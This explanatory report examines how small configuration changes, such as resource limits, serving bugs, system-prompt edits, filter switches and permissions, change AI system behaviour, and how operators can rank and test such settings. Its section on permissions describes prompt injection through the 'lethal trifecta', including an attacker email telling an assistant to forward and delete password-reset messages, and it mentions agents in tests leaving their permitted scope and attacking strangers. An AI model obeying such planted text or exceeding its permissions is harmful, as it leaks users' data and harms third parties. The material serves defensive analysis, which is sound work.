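A coding agent's performance also depends on the machine that runs its commands. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent completes by typing commands. Each task runs in a container, an isolated environment for which the benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power. Anthropic kept the Claude model, the harness and the tasks the same and tried six resource limits, from exactly the recommended amount to no limit at all. The success rate was six percentage points higher with no limit than with the recommended amount, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.01).

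The increase had two parts with different causes. With limits at exactly the recommended amount, the system killed a container as soon as its memory use briefly went over, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors like this. Tripling the limit reduced these errors to 2.1%, but the success rate rose by less than two points, which could be noise. Most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above three times the recommended amount, the success rate rose by almost four more points even though errors fell by only 1.6 points. The agent was now solving tasks it could not have solved before, for example by installing large software packages.

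One task requires fitting a statistical model. Some AI models first install the usual Python data science packages, and under a tight memory limit the container runs out of memory before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch with the standard library, which works under a tight or a looser limit. The memory setting therefore affects which of two models looks better, and someone who reads only the final score could easily mistake a crash for a lack of skill.

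The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems that need less memory. Five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic advises skepticism when models on a public ranking differ by less than three points, unless the test settings are published and match. By that standard, the 3% drop from the word limit is borderline, though Anthropic was comparing two prompts on its own systems. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since used Anthropic's method to set the resources for Terminal-Bench 4.0.

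### One model at several hosts

OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, so any company can host the model and sell access to it. In August 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis ran it at several hosts on the 2025 AIME, a 30-question mathematics competition, with the reasoning effort set to high. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the median scores from 32 runs at each host. Six hosts scored 93.3%, Amazon scored 83.3%, and Microsoft's Azure scored 80.0%.

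Azure scored low because it was running an old version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, that ignored the reasoning-effort setting. Every request ran at medium effort, whatever the customer had asked for. After Microsoft fixed the fault, Azure's median rose by four questions in 30, to 93.3%. Anthropic had found only a slight loss from the same change, from high to medium effort, in Claude Code. The results don't conflict, because the two models are different and competition mathematics probably depends more on long reasoning than most programming tasks do.

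The lowest score, 36.7%, doesn't belong in this comparison because it came from CompactifAI, a company that sells heavily compressed versions of open models and so wasn't serving the same weights. Amazon's score was 80.0% in the updated results of 20 August, and Willison had found no explanation for the original gap. Amazon also trailed outside mathematics. Durner reports in *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies* that it was 6.3 points behind the leading host on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions.

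Sometimes a fault in the serving software breaks an agent almost completely. Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2 made 1,286 valid tool calls in a test of 4,000 requests on the company's own service. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that the model at first made only 218 in the same test when run on vLLM.

Most of the failures came from one missing option. A chat model's input is supposed to end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Kimi's software added the marker only if the serving program, vLLM, passed on that option. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only the options that a model's software explicitly declared. Kimi's software hadn't declared this one, so vLLM dropped it without an error message. Without the marker, the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of calling a tool.

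Two smaller faults made things worse. vLLM converted empty messages into a format that put stray code into the prompt, and it rejected valid tool calls whose labels didn't match Kimi's exact pattern. After the repairs, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000 (vLLM's article gives both 971 and 1,007). Most of the remaining gap came from calls to tools that weren't available in the current request. Moonshot's service prevents these calls by restricting what the model can write.

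Moonshot says such differences between hosts are widespread. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users reported to wrong settings for how the model picks each token, including temperature. Moonshot competes with these hosts and benefits if customers distrust them, but the tests of gpt-oss-120b and the repairs to vLLM show the same kind of problem without relying on Moonshot's word.

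### Grok in May 2025

Some of the best-known changes to a chatbot's instructions happened at Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, whose chatbot Grok answers users' posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory, in reply to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that when a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok supplied them and then discussed attacks on white farmers. Other users who got such replies had asked about a wrestling match or how often HBO had renamed its streaming service, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

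A New York Times reporter first documented the behavior, and CNBC and Gizmodo independently confirmed it, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

The cause is less certain. xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone made an "unauthorized modification" to the bot's system prompt that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The statement didn't include the inserted text or name the person, so outsiders couldn't check the wording, the time, or whether the change was unauthorized. The explanation is plausible, since the bot kept returning to one subject whatever people asked and stopped within hours. A change to the weights would be a slower and less likely way to get that result.

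Grok's own statements about its instructions are not useful evidence, because they conflict. It wrote to some users that it had instructions to treat "white genocide" as real, and to CNBC that it had no such programming. On 15 May, it questioned whether six million Jews had died in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that an instruction to distrust mainstream accounts may have affected its answers on this subject, but the text of that instruction came from Grok.

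xAI then began to publish Grok's system prompts, which allowed outsiders to read them but didn't give a full picture of the system. In February 2025, xAI had removed an instruction that shielded Musk and Donald Trump from being named as sources of misinformation. Grok's answers on the subject remained softer afterwards, so The Decoder suspects that xAI also used controls outside the prompt.

### Grok in July 2025

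Outsiders had more evidence in July because one possible cause, a change to Grok's published prompt, was public. xAI made the change over the weekend of 4 July. PolitiFact reports that the prompt now told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

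xAI blamed a different change. According to the company's statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought a set of old instructions back into use, and it was live for 16 hours. These instructions led the bot to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, even when the posts were extremist, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains. A bot with such an instruction would write something harmless under a harmless post and something vile under a vile one, so a test with ordinary questions might not reveal the problem.

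Anyone could verify the posts and the edits to the published prompt, but the update and the old instructions are known only from xAI's account. It is hard to tell how much each change contributed. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) linked users' complaints to the published prompt on the morning of 8 July. By then, however, the update had been live for almost nine hours, so either change could have caused that morning's complaints.

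xAI and Musk also gave different explanations. The company's apology of 12 July called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted in Firstpost's *Elon Musk's AI firm issues apology after Grok chatbot praises Hitler*. In a post of the same date, Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in at the level of the foundation model, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. Both could be partly right. An instruction to copy extremist posts does harm only if the model is willing to follow it.

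xAI removed the permission to be politically incorrect from Grok 3's prompt after the posts. But The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* found a similar permission, limited to well-supported claims, in the prompt of the next model. xAI apparently didn't consider that sentence dangerous by itself. The company had promised in May to prevent prompt changes without review, and the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked which checks it had actually introduced.

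Nobody has published the share of Grok's replies that were extremist, so there is no measured effect size for either episode. The New York Times did, however, test how Grok's answers to a fixed set of political questions changed. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those on government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on social issues such as abortion. A few short sentences evidently shifted many answers but did not give xAI full control over them.

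### Different words with the same meaning

The edits to Grok's prompt changed what the instructions meant. Researchers disagree about how much wording matters when the meaning stays the same. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reports that Sclar and colleagues found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points in 2023 when they varied only formatting, such as spacing, capital letters and separators. That maximum comes from models that are now old. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) notes that Sclar and colleagues concluded researchers should report a range of scores across plausible formats.

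Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. Many benchmarks use rigid scoring rules. For a multiple-choice question, the scoring program may compare the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D, without letting it write an answer. A prompt that labels the options with numbers can distort such a score even if the model can answer correctly. Other programs search the text for an exact phrase and count a correct paraphrase as wrong.

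Hua and colleagues gave seven models the same questions in 12 wordings and scored the answers twice, once with the usual rules and once with another language model as judge. On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under the rules, with a standard deviation of 28 points across the wordings. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points, so the wording had hardly changed Gemma-2's overall accuracy, and most of the apparent effect came from the scoring. The ranking of the models was also far more stable with the judge. For mathematics answers, well-designed rules that recognized equivalent formulas gave scores about as stable as the judge's.

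Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, disagree that the problem is mostly scoring. They altered benchmark questions with typos, extra spaces, stray symbols and paraphrases, and tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. For each type of change, they took the version that lowered a model's score most on each of six benchmarks and averaged the drops. Typos and similar changes to words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3. Paraphrases lowered Claude's score by only 0.4 points but GPT-5's by 5.7.

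These figures are high as estimates of a typical effect because they use the worst version of each type. Romanou and colleagues also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and they tested every model only once per question, so they can't separate the effect of the prompt from random variation. They acknowledge that their main finding, that prompt changes account for up to half of the variance in a model's performance, is an upper limit.

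The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since Hua and colleagues tested paraphrases but not typos. Claude's small drop on paraphrases fits their view, but GPT-5's larger drop doesn't. Rescoring GPT-5's answers with a judge would show how many points it lost for correct answers in an unexpected form.

The average can also stay stable while individual answers change, if a new wording corrects some answers and makes about as many others wrong. In a check by human annotators, Hua and colleagues found that 73% of questions got the same verdict, right or wrong, under all 12 wordings, which they present as evidence that wording has minimal impact. For the other 27%, at least one wording changed the verdict. On GPQA Diamond, that share was 48%.

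Sadrieh measured this pattern in four models. On average, 54% of the variability for individual examples came from how particular wordings interacted with particular examples, and a single wording was rarely the best or the worst for every example. A system prompt change that improves average performance may therefore still break requests that used to work.

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) argues that sensitivity to wording is a basic property of a model's ability and shouldn't be averaged away as noise. It tested 12,000 instructions in 11 versions each and found that instructions with higher average scores tended to have more stable scores across versions (*R*² = 0.70). Part of that relationship is probably arithmetic, because 11 scores can't differ much if their average is close to the maximum.

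The exact form of an answer matters when a program has to read it, as the *Augur* test showed, even though rigid scoring is a flaw in a benchmark. Suppose the help-desk assistant sorts requests into five categories for a ticketing program that accepts only the exact names. If a friendlier system prompt led the model to write "password problem" instead of "passwords", a human judge would accept the answer, but the ticket would not reach a technician.

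## Why can a small change have such a large effect?

Most of the large effects in the earlier cases depend on what surrounds the changed value. For example, a friendlier system prompt can cause support tickets to be lost if the program that reads the model's output accepts only exact category names. Six mechanisms, sometimes in combination, explain nearly all of these effects, and the total effect grows with the number of requests the setting applies to. These mechanisms don't show that small changes usually have large effects, and the few available counts suggest that most don't.

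### A switch for a whole safeguard

An on/off setting can't change by a small amount. Suppose a model writes a harmful answer to 10% of harmful requests, and an output filter blocks 95% of those answers. Users then get harmful answers to 0.5% of harmful requests. Turning the filter off raises that to 10%, a 20-fold increase. The size of the increase depends only on the share of harmful answers the filter misses, so turning off a better filter causes a larger relative increase. If the filter missed only 1% of harmful answers, turning it off would multiply the number reaching users by 100.

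A second safeguard limits the damage if it catches harmful answers that the first one misses. If another filter also blocked 95% of the harmful answers that reached it, switching off one of the two would raise the share from 0.025% to 0.5%. That is still a 20-fold increase, but far fewer harmful answers get through than when the only filter is switched off. If both filters miss exactly the same answers, switching off either one changes nothing.

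The effect also depends on whether anyone sends harmful requests. The flag that disabled Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers on contractors' traffic removed both blocking and logging for eleven months, but the later review found no clear misuse.

### A permission that completes a path

Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. Untrusted content is any text or image that an attacker could have created. The attack works because language models follow instructions in whatever they read and can't reliably tell the operator's instructions from a stranger's. In one of Willison's examples, an attacker emails the assistant and asks it to forward its owner's password-reset messages and then delete them.

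Three permissions that can each be on or off give eight combinations, and the path is complete only when all three are on. Granting one permission therefore opens the path only if the other two are already on, which is one of four possible cases. An engineer who has granted two of them without trouble has learned very little about the effect of granting the third. Removing any one of the three closes the path again, and Willison notes that vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the channel that could send data out.

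A single setting can supply two of the three. If the help-desk assistant's IT guides contain anything confidential, the assistant already has private data. Switching web access from "off" to "on" would expose it to pages that strangers wrote, and would probably also give it a way to send data out, since the web addresses it requests can contain stolen text.

This kind of theft requires all three permissions, but other harms need different combinations. An agent that reads untrusted text and can delete files doesn't need access to private data to do damage. In AISI's tests, internet access led to attacks on strangers because the agents also had a hacking task and no filter against hacking.

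### A link between two groups

If one shared connection gives ten agents access to twenty tools, it creates 10 × 20 = 200 new agent-tool pairs. The number of new pairs is the number of agents times the number of tools, even though the configuration may grow by only one line.

Letting agents call one another has a similar effect, as in the ServiceNow default that AppOmni reported. Suppose each of ten agents has two tools of its own, which makes 20 agent-tool pairs. If every agent can pass tasks to every other, each can in effect use all 20 tools. The number of pairs rises to 200, although nobody has given any agent a new tool.

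This can happen only if the tools accept requests from any agent. A tool that checks who made the original request, and applies that person's or agent's permissions, would block many of the new pairs. Most of the remaining pairs will be harmless or useless, so only a minority of the 200 possible pairs are dangerous. If four of the ten agents can read private data and three of the twenty tools can send data out, 12 of the 200 pairs combine two parts of Willison's path.

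### A small change at every step

An agent may take dozens of steps in one run, so a setting that slightly changes each step can change the run as a whole a great deal. Let *p* be the chance that the agent leaves its permitted scope at any one step. If the steps are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in *n* steps is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Steps in a run | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|
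| 5 | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| 500 | 39.4% | 99.3% |

Over 50 steps, a rise of 0.9 percentage points per step becomes almost 35 points per run. Someone who tested 100 single steps with each setting could easily miss the difference. The same arithmetic applies to the bug in Claude Code that deleted earlier reasoning on every turn instead of once.

If a filter stops 95% of attacks, an attacker with 14 independent tries has a better than even chance of getting through. This helps explain why Willison calls 95% a failing grade in web security.

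The steps of a real run are not independent. With a 1% chance of going wrong at each of 50 steps, the share of runs that go wrong at least once could be as low as 1%, if one run in a hundred goes wrong at every step and the others never do, or as high as 50%, if no run goes wrong more than once. Real agents probably fall between 1% and the 39.5% that the formula gives, because some tasks are much more likely than others to lead a model outside its scope, and a model that has gone outside it once may well continue. Most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests came from one long effort by one agent. Such clustering would make the formula overstate how many runs go wrong and understate how badly the worst ones do.

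The chance per step may also change during a run. In Anthropic's replays, a reminder of the permitted scope stopped Mythos 5 far less often once the model had taken three more turns. A rate measured at the start of a run may therefore underestimate the rate in later steps.

### Assumptions that nobody wrote down

Cloudflare's outage began with a query that worked only while users could see a single copy of a table. That assumption wasn't written down anywhere, so nobody had broken a rule.

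In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) drew on their experience at Google to describe this kind of problem as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Their basic example is a model that learns from many input signals. If one signal changes, the importance of all the others may change too, so engineers can't improve one input in isolation. They extended the principle to learning settings, data selection, thresholds and nearly anything else adjustable.

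Taken literally, the slogan is too strong for the systems discussed here. Much of the original argument concerns models that engineers retrain or that keep learning, whereas a configuration change does not change the weights. The paper also relies on examples and experience rather than measurements. Many changes have little measurable effect, as Hua and colleagues found when they reworded questions.

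The paper's account of hidden dependencies applies much more directly to deployed models. Sculley and colleagues use the term "undeclared consumers" for systems that use a model's output without the knowledge of the model's owners, often by reading it from a log. Suppose the company's security team produces a weekly report that counts each entry in the help-desk assistant's filter log as an incident. Lowering the filter threshold would then alarm the security team, which the IT team never thought to tell about the change. Even correcting a consistently wrong signal can make results worse, because the systems that use it have probably adapted to the error.

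A setting can also become wrong without anyone editing it. An engineer chooses a threshold to suit a particular model's scores, and when the model changes, the same number may be too strict or too lax.

Sculley and colleagues note that a mature system can have far more lines of configuration than of ordinary code, and that each line of configuration is a chance for a mistake, yet both researchers and engineers tend to treat configuration as an afterthought. The right value of one setting often depends on another, and someone who reads the settings one at a time won't see these constraints. For example, turning on one input may require more memory, while a second input may be too slow to use alongside a third.

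Old code adds more assumptions. The paper cites the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete experimental code behaved unexpectedly. An unstated assumption does serious damage only if a change violates it and the component that relies on it cannot fail safely. If Cloudflare's proxy had rejected the oversized file and kept using the previous one, visitors would probably not have noticed anything.

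### Settings that contradict each other

In Anthropic's security tests, the prompt stated that the models had no internet access, but the network allowed it. When two settings conflict like this, the software enforces one, and the other is only text that the model reads. The model's behavior then depends on how it interprets the conflict, and the operator hasn't tested that because nobody expected the settings to conflict.

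The effect of a contradiction between the prompt and the network depends on its direction. If the prompt promises web access and the network blocks it, the agent wastes some steps and perhaps fails at its task. If the prompt denies access that the network allows, only the model's own restraint keeps the agent off the web. An engineer can create the second situation by opening a connection for some other purpose and not updating the prompt, which was accurate until then.

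In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) had coding agents find and operate specialist models for scientific tasks, such as one that helps estimate the redshift of galaxies (how far their light has shifted towards red) from images. Some prompts asked the agent to verify its answer, and the strictest told it not to submit an answer unless its own check was convincing. These instructions had little effect on how the agents checked their work, but a dedicated verification tool changed it substantially. The tool didn't force the agents to check anything, so it differs from a closed network, but the result suggests that a sentence in a prompt can be a weak substitute for a change to the software.

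Even settings that don't openly conflict can combine in unexpected ways. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers translated three texts that an agent reads: its policy, its tool descriptions, and the error messages its tools return. Before the experiment, they registered a prediction that the error messages would matter most, but translating only the tool descriptions had the largest effect, lowering the measured outcome rate from 9.8% to about 0.6%. Translating all three texts lowered it to about 1.8%, so the separate effects don't add up to the combined one. The researchers warn that the gap between 0.6% and 1.8% may reflect drift between batches of runs, and they don't claim to know the cause. The drop from 9.8% is much larger than that gap, and it came from a change that kept the intended meaning.

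### How many requests one value covers

The number of extra bad outcomes is the change in their rate multiplied by the number of requests affected, so even a change of a fraction of a percentage point can matter in a large service. Configuration often applies to all traffic at once, as Cloudflare's feature file did. Surfing Complexity's *Why do config changes keep coming up in major incidents?* (2021), a blog post by a software engineer, tentatively suggests that configuration may be global by nature more often than code is. It says more confidently that companies build tools for releasing code gradually before they build them for configuration, as Netflix did, which would mean that part of the danger comes from how companies handle configuration.

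### How often small changes cause trouble

Companies and journalists write about the configuration changes that went badly wrong. A large company can make thousands of changes a day, and nobody reports the ones that have no effect. Published incidents can therefore show that a small change sometimes has a large effect, but not how often. For instance, Willison has tagged 30 of his posts with the name of his three-permission problem. The posts are strong evidence that the problem exists, but they can't show how many agents have all three permissions and have never leaked anything.

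Surfing Complexity considers the same objection, that configuration changes appear in so many outages only because they are so common, but doubts it. It argues that configuration changes really are riskier, mainly because configuration is harder to test and has weaker release tools. These are good reasons to expect a higher risk, but it gives no counts to support them.

Studies that look only at incidents can't show how risky a configuration change is, because they don't count the changes that caused no incident. *Failures and Fixes* (2020) concludes that configuration changes are just as risky as code changes but that companies often test and release them less carefully. Incident reports could support the claim about testing and release, but not the comparison of risk. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) attributes 13% of the network incidents inside Facebook's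 data centers from 2011 to 2018 to misconfiguration, and lists no conclusive cause for another 29%. The 13% could reflect a high risk per change or a very low one, depending on how many configuration changes were made.

Pope and Sillito (2026), in *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution*, compared the changes that engineers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, made after 477 incident reports with a random sample of their other changes. A disproportionate share of the post-incident changes were in a repository of server configuration. The faults may have begun elsewhere, though, because configuration is often the quickest place to add a limit or a safeguard, whatever caused the incident.

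The best count comes from *Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026), which examined about 175,000 changes that the bank ING made to its live systems between November 2022 and October 2023. About 2.4% of them, or roughly 4,000, had a recorded link to an incident in the top two of five priority levels. The paper also cites Google's estimate that changes cause roughly 70% of its outages. The 2.4% is a share of changes, while the 70% is a share of outages, so the 70% alone could make changes seem far more dangerous than they are.

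ING's figure has limits as an estimate for AI configuration. It covers hardware, networks and software as well as settings, and it doesn't separate small changes from large ones. Some links between changes and incidents are probably missing, because they depend on engineers naming the responsible change in the incident record. All the changes had gone through the bank's approval process, and a team without one might do worse. But a priority 2 incident has only a medium impact on one part of the business, so the share of changes with a large effect is below 2.4% if the records are roughly complete.

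The bank's results also show that dangerous changes are hard to predict. ING uses rules to score the risk of each planned change, based on factors such as its complexity, the services affected and past incidents. Only about 4% of the changes rated high risk caused an incident, which isn't much better than picking changes at random. Machine-learning models caught more of the harmful changes, but at most 5% of the changes they flagged caused an incident.

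Experiments at Microsoft's search engine, Bing, suggest how rarely a small change brings a large benefit. In 2012, an employee suggested lengthening ad headlines by adding the first line of the text below. The idea waited for more than six months because nobody thought it important. When a developer tested it on real users, revenue rose by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States, and the increase set off an alarm for suspiciously high revenue. *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a book on such experiments, adds that Bing runs more than 10,000 experiments a year and that a simple change with so large a benefit appears only once every few years, which works out to fewer than one in 20,000 experiments. The rate for harmful changes could be quite different, since people choose experiments that they hope will help, and it is usually easier to break a system than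 to improve it by 12%.

No AI company appears to have published a comparable rate for its own configuration changes. The closest substitutes are experiments with published results for every configuration tested, including those that made no difference. Wiedmann and colleagues tested 432 configurations on each of four tasks, in 18,240 runs. About 54% of the variation in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration, so differences between configurations, including the choice of model, accounted for less than half. The information given to the agent had the largest effect, ahead of model size and the time allowed. Extra time helped only if the agent had enough information, or a capable enough model, to use it. However, these changes were substantial, and the most informative prompt contained a full recipe for the task, so the result doesn't show that a short edit would have as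 large an effect.

Two other comparisons fit this pattern. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) tests how well AI agents can stand in for human participants in research studies. Rewording the prompt without changing its information changed the score by at most 8.8 percentage points, while scores varied by more than 32 points across agent designs. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) found that the software framework around the model accounted for more of the variation in coding agents' behavior than the model did in 44 of 63 comparisons. A framework contains many settings and a lot of code, so replacing it is not a small change either.

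Some apparent effects of small changes may be noise. *ACED-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents gather and use evidence about causes, reran several models without changing anything to check its results. Claude Opus 5.5 scored within four points of its first run on both measures. GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 50% to 35% on one measure and from 43% to 22% on the other, and both drops would pass the usual test of statistical significance. An operator who had edited one word of the prompt between those two runs would have had convincing but false evidence that the edit caused the drops.

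## How can operators find their high-impact settings?

Most configuration changes do little, and few operators have time to test every setting thoroughly. They can start by listing all the settings, ranking them by the damage a wrong value could do, and concentrating on the ones near the top. They can often work out what a permission change makes possible before running any tests, but they have to measure the effect of a new system prompt or filter threshold.

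### Listing the settings

The IT team chose the values of all eight settings in the original table for the help-desk assistant. A complete list also includes values that nobody on the team chose. Suppose the team reads through the vendor's documentation and the application's code and finds four more:

- The vendor's shield against indirect attacks is off, because that is the default.
- The configuration asks for the "latest" version of the model, so the vendor decides which weights answer.
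- The supplier of the e-mail tool decides which fields the assistant can fill in.
- A flag in the code exempts the IT team's test account from the output filter and its log.

The flag does little harm while it covers one account. But a flag of this kind turned off Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers on contractors' traffic, so the list should record which accounts have the flag today, not only those the team intended.

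Suppliers change their tools more often than an operator might expect. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which the supplier publishes each tool's name, description and accepted arguments. A user approves the tool once, but the supplier can add arguments in any later release. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) describes a tool for running commands that at first accepted only a command and a time limit. The next version also let the agent choose the program that interprets the command, so a safety rule written for one interpreter was no longer enough to control what could run.

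Ameur and colleagues compared successive releases of 39 public packages and found 580 cases in which a tool's arguments had changed but every old call still worked. In 412 of them (71%), the agent could pass something it couldn't before. That share overstates the danger because many new arguments only limit the number of results. Checking by hand, they found at least 76 changes to arguments that affect what the tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs, most of them in a few packages. They also surveyed eight programs that connect to such tools or scan them, and found no evidence that any of the eight asks for approval again after such a change, though they couldn't tell for two.

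Reviewing every changed argument list in this sample would have required 1,197 reviews. Ameur and colleagues propose reviewing only the changes that might give the agent new options, which would have required 645. Neither method detects a change in a tool's behavior if its argument list stays the same.

### Ranking them

For each setting, the team asks how much harm a wrong value could plausibly do, how much traffic it would affect, how hard the damage would be to undo, and how hard the failure would be to notice. It scores each answer from 1 to 3, with 3 being the worst. For harm, 1 means inconvenience, 2 means bad or missing answers, and 3 means a leak or an unauthorized action.

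| Setting | Worst plausible result | Harm | Traffic | Undoing | Noticing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable folders | Employees get answers from salary files | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Web access | A web page tricks the assistant into sending data out | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| E-mail tool's fields (supplier) | A new attachment field puts company files in drafts | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| E-mail sending | The assistant sends messages that nobody has read | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
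| Filter exemption flag | Every account skips the filter and its log | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Model version (vendor) | A new model gives worse answers | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| System prompt | Tickets go to the wrong technician | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Conversation memory | An employee's details appear on a shared computer | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Shield against indirect attacks | Hidden text in a guide distorts answers | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
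| Filter threshold | One employee in four gets no answer | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter logging | Nobody knows what the filter blocked | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reasoning effort | Answers are slow or careless | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The table is sorted by harm, then by the sum of the other three scores (three settings still tie). Sorting by the sum of all four scores would move filter logging from eleventh place to a tie for third. There is a case for the higher rank, because a missing log hurts nobody directly but can hide the failure of other settings. A team that agrees can protect the log regardless of its rank.

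Published schemes differ in how they weigh an action's reversibility and reach. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which tests software that restricts what agents may do, gives an unneeded but reversible read a weight of 1 and an irreversible action that affects other people or money a weight of 27. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) raises an action's risk level by one step if it can't be undone and by another if it affects more than ten entities. These numbers are all judgments, and ING's rules for scoring risky changes did little better than chance, so a ranking like this is useful for deciding what to test first but is not a forecast.

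Each score also assumes that the other settings keep their current values. For example, the shield ranks low because the assistant reads only the company's own guides. If web access were on, the shield would rank near the top.

### What a change makes reachable

To see how permissions combine, the team can draw a point for each component and data store, and an arrow wherever information can pass from one to another. For example, the drawing for a proposal to turn on web access might have five arrows.

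| Arrow | What creates it |
|---|---|
| IT guides → assistant | Readable folders |
| Assistant → e-mail draft | E-mail tool |
| E-mail draft → technician | The employee presses "send" |
| Web pages → assistant | Web access (proposed) |
| Assistant → any web server | Web access (proposed) |

The team then picks a starting point and follows the arrows outward, marking everything they reach, until there is nothing new to mark. From the IT guides, the existing arrows lead to the assistant, a draft and a technician. The proposed arrows also lead to any web server without passing through a person. A stranger's web page currently leads nowhere, but with web access it leads to the assistant and everything the assistant's arrows reach. If the readable folder also changes to "/", the first arrow starts from the whole company drive, and salary files can reach a stranger's server.

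*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) extends the method to several agents. An arrow connects two agents if one can write to something the other can read, even if nobody meant to link them. For example, if the help-desk assistant could edit the IT guides, a stranger's web page could influence every other agent that reads the guides. Agents that can exchange messages get arrows in both directions, because replies can carry instructions too. The drawing should also include approvals, because an agent that can't open a file may still be able to approve somebody else's access to it. The paper supports the method with an illustrative example rather than measurements. The method is deliberately cautious, so an arrow means only that influence is possible.

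Software can answer the same kind of question when the permissions are written as logical rules. In an example from *Euclid-MCP* (2026), a user asks whether an intern could deploy code after being promoted to senior developer. The program changes the intern's role and reapplies the rules, and the answer goes from no to yes.

The drawing has to start from the permissions that are live now, including login tokens left over from finished tasks. *CreepScope* (2026), which studies the access agents still have after using it, treats the correctness of each single authorization and least privilege over a permission's whole life as different properties. (Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its job requires.)

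Widening a permission can also break something. *Agenra* (2026) gives an example with two single-use permissions, the first covering only file B and the second only file A. Someone extends the first to cover either file. If the software uses the first permission that fits, a call on file A now uses up the only permission that covers file B, and a later call on B fails. A reachability check would miss this because both files are still reachable at the start.

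### Testing the paths

A path in the drawing may never carry anything harmful in practice. In *AgentRaft*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a similar drawing for agents' tools, with an arrow wherever one tool's output could serve as another's input. They wrote requests to send an agent down each path and checked whether it passed on more data than the user wanted or the task needed. In their motivating example, a user asks an agent to e-mail a payment date and amount to an auditor, and the agent includes the credit card number.

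Researchers found 608 paths from a data source to an outside recipient and tried five requests on each. The agent passed on too much data at least once on 347 of them, or 57%. That rate is high for ordinary requests with no attacker, but the tests ran in an environment the researchers had built, not in companies' live systems.

The drawing made the search much faster. In one scenario with 94 leaking paths, 150 requests guided by the drawing exposed 93 of them, while 150 requests written without it exposed 11. The 94 paths seem to be ones the method had found earlier, so this result is better evidence of speed than of completeness. A manual check showed that the drawing contained 301 of 321 real connections between tools. The test would miss any path that depends on one of the 20 missing connections.

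### Software that restricts permissions

Once the team knows which permissions are dangerous, it can ask which ones the assistant needs. The answer depends partly on how detailed the rules are. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that rules can restrict which tools an agent sees, at which steps it may call them, which arguments it may use, how much data comes back, and what it may delegate to another agent. The review notes that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate such rules, and recommends measuring wrongly denied calls and the burden on users as well as prevented attacks.

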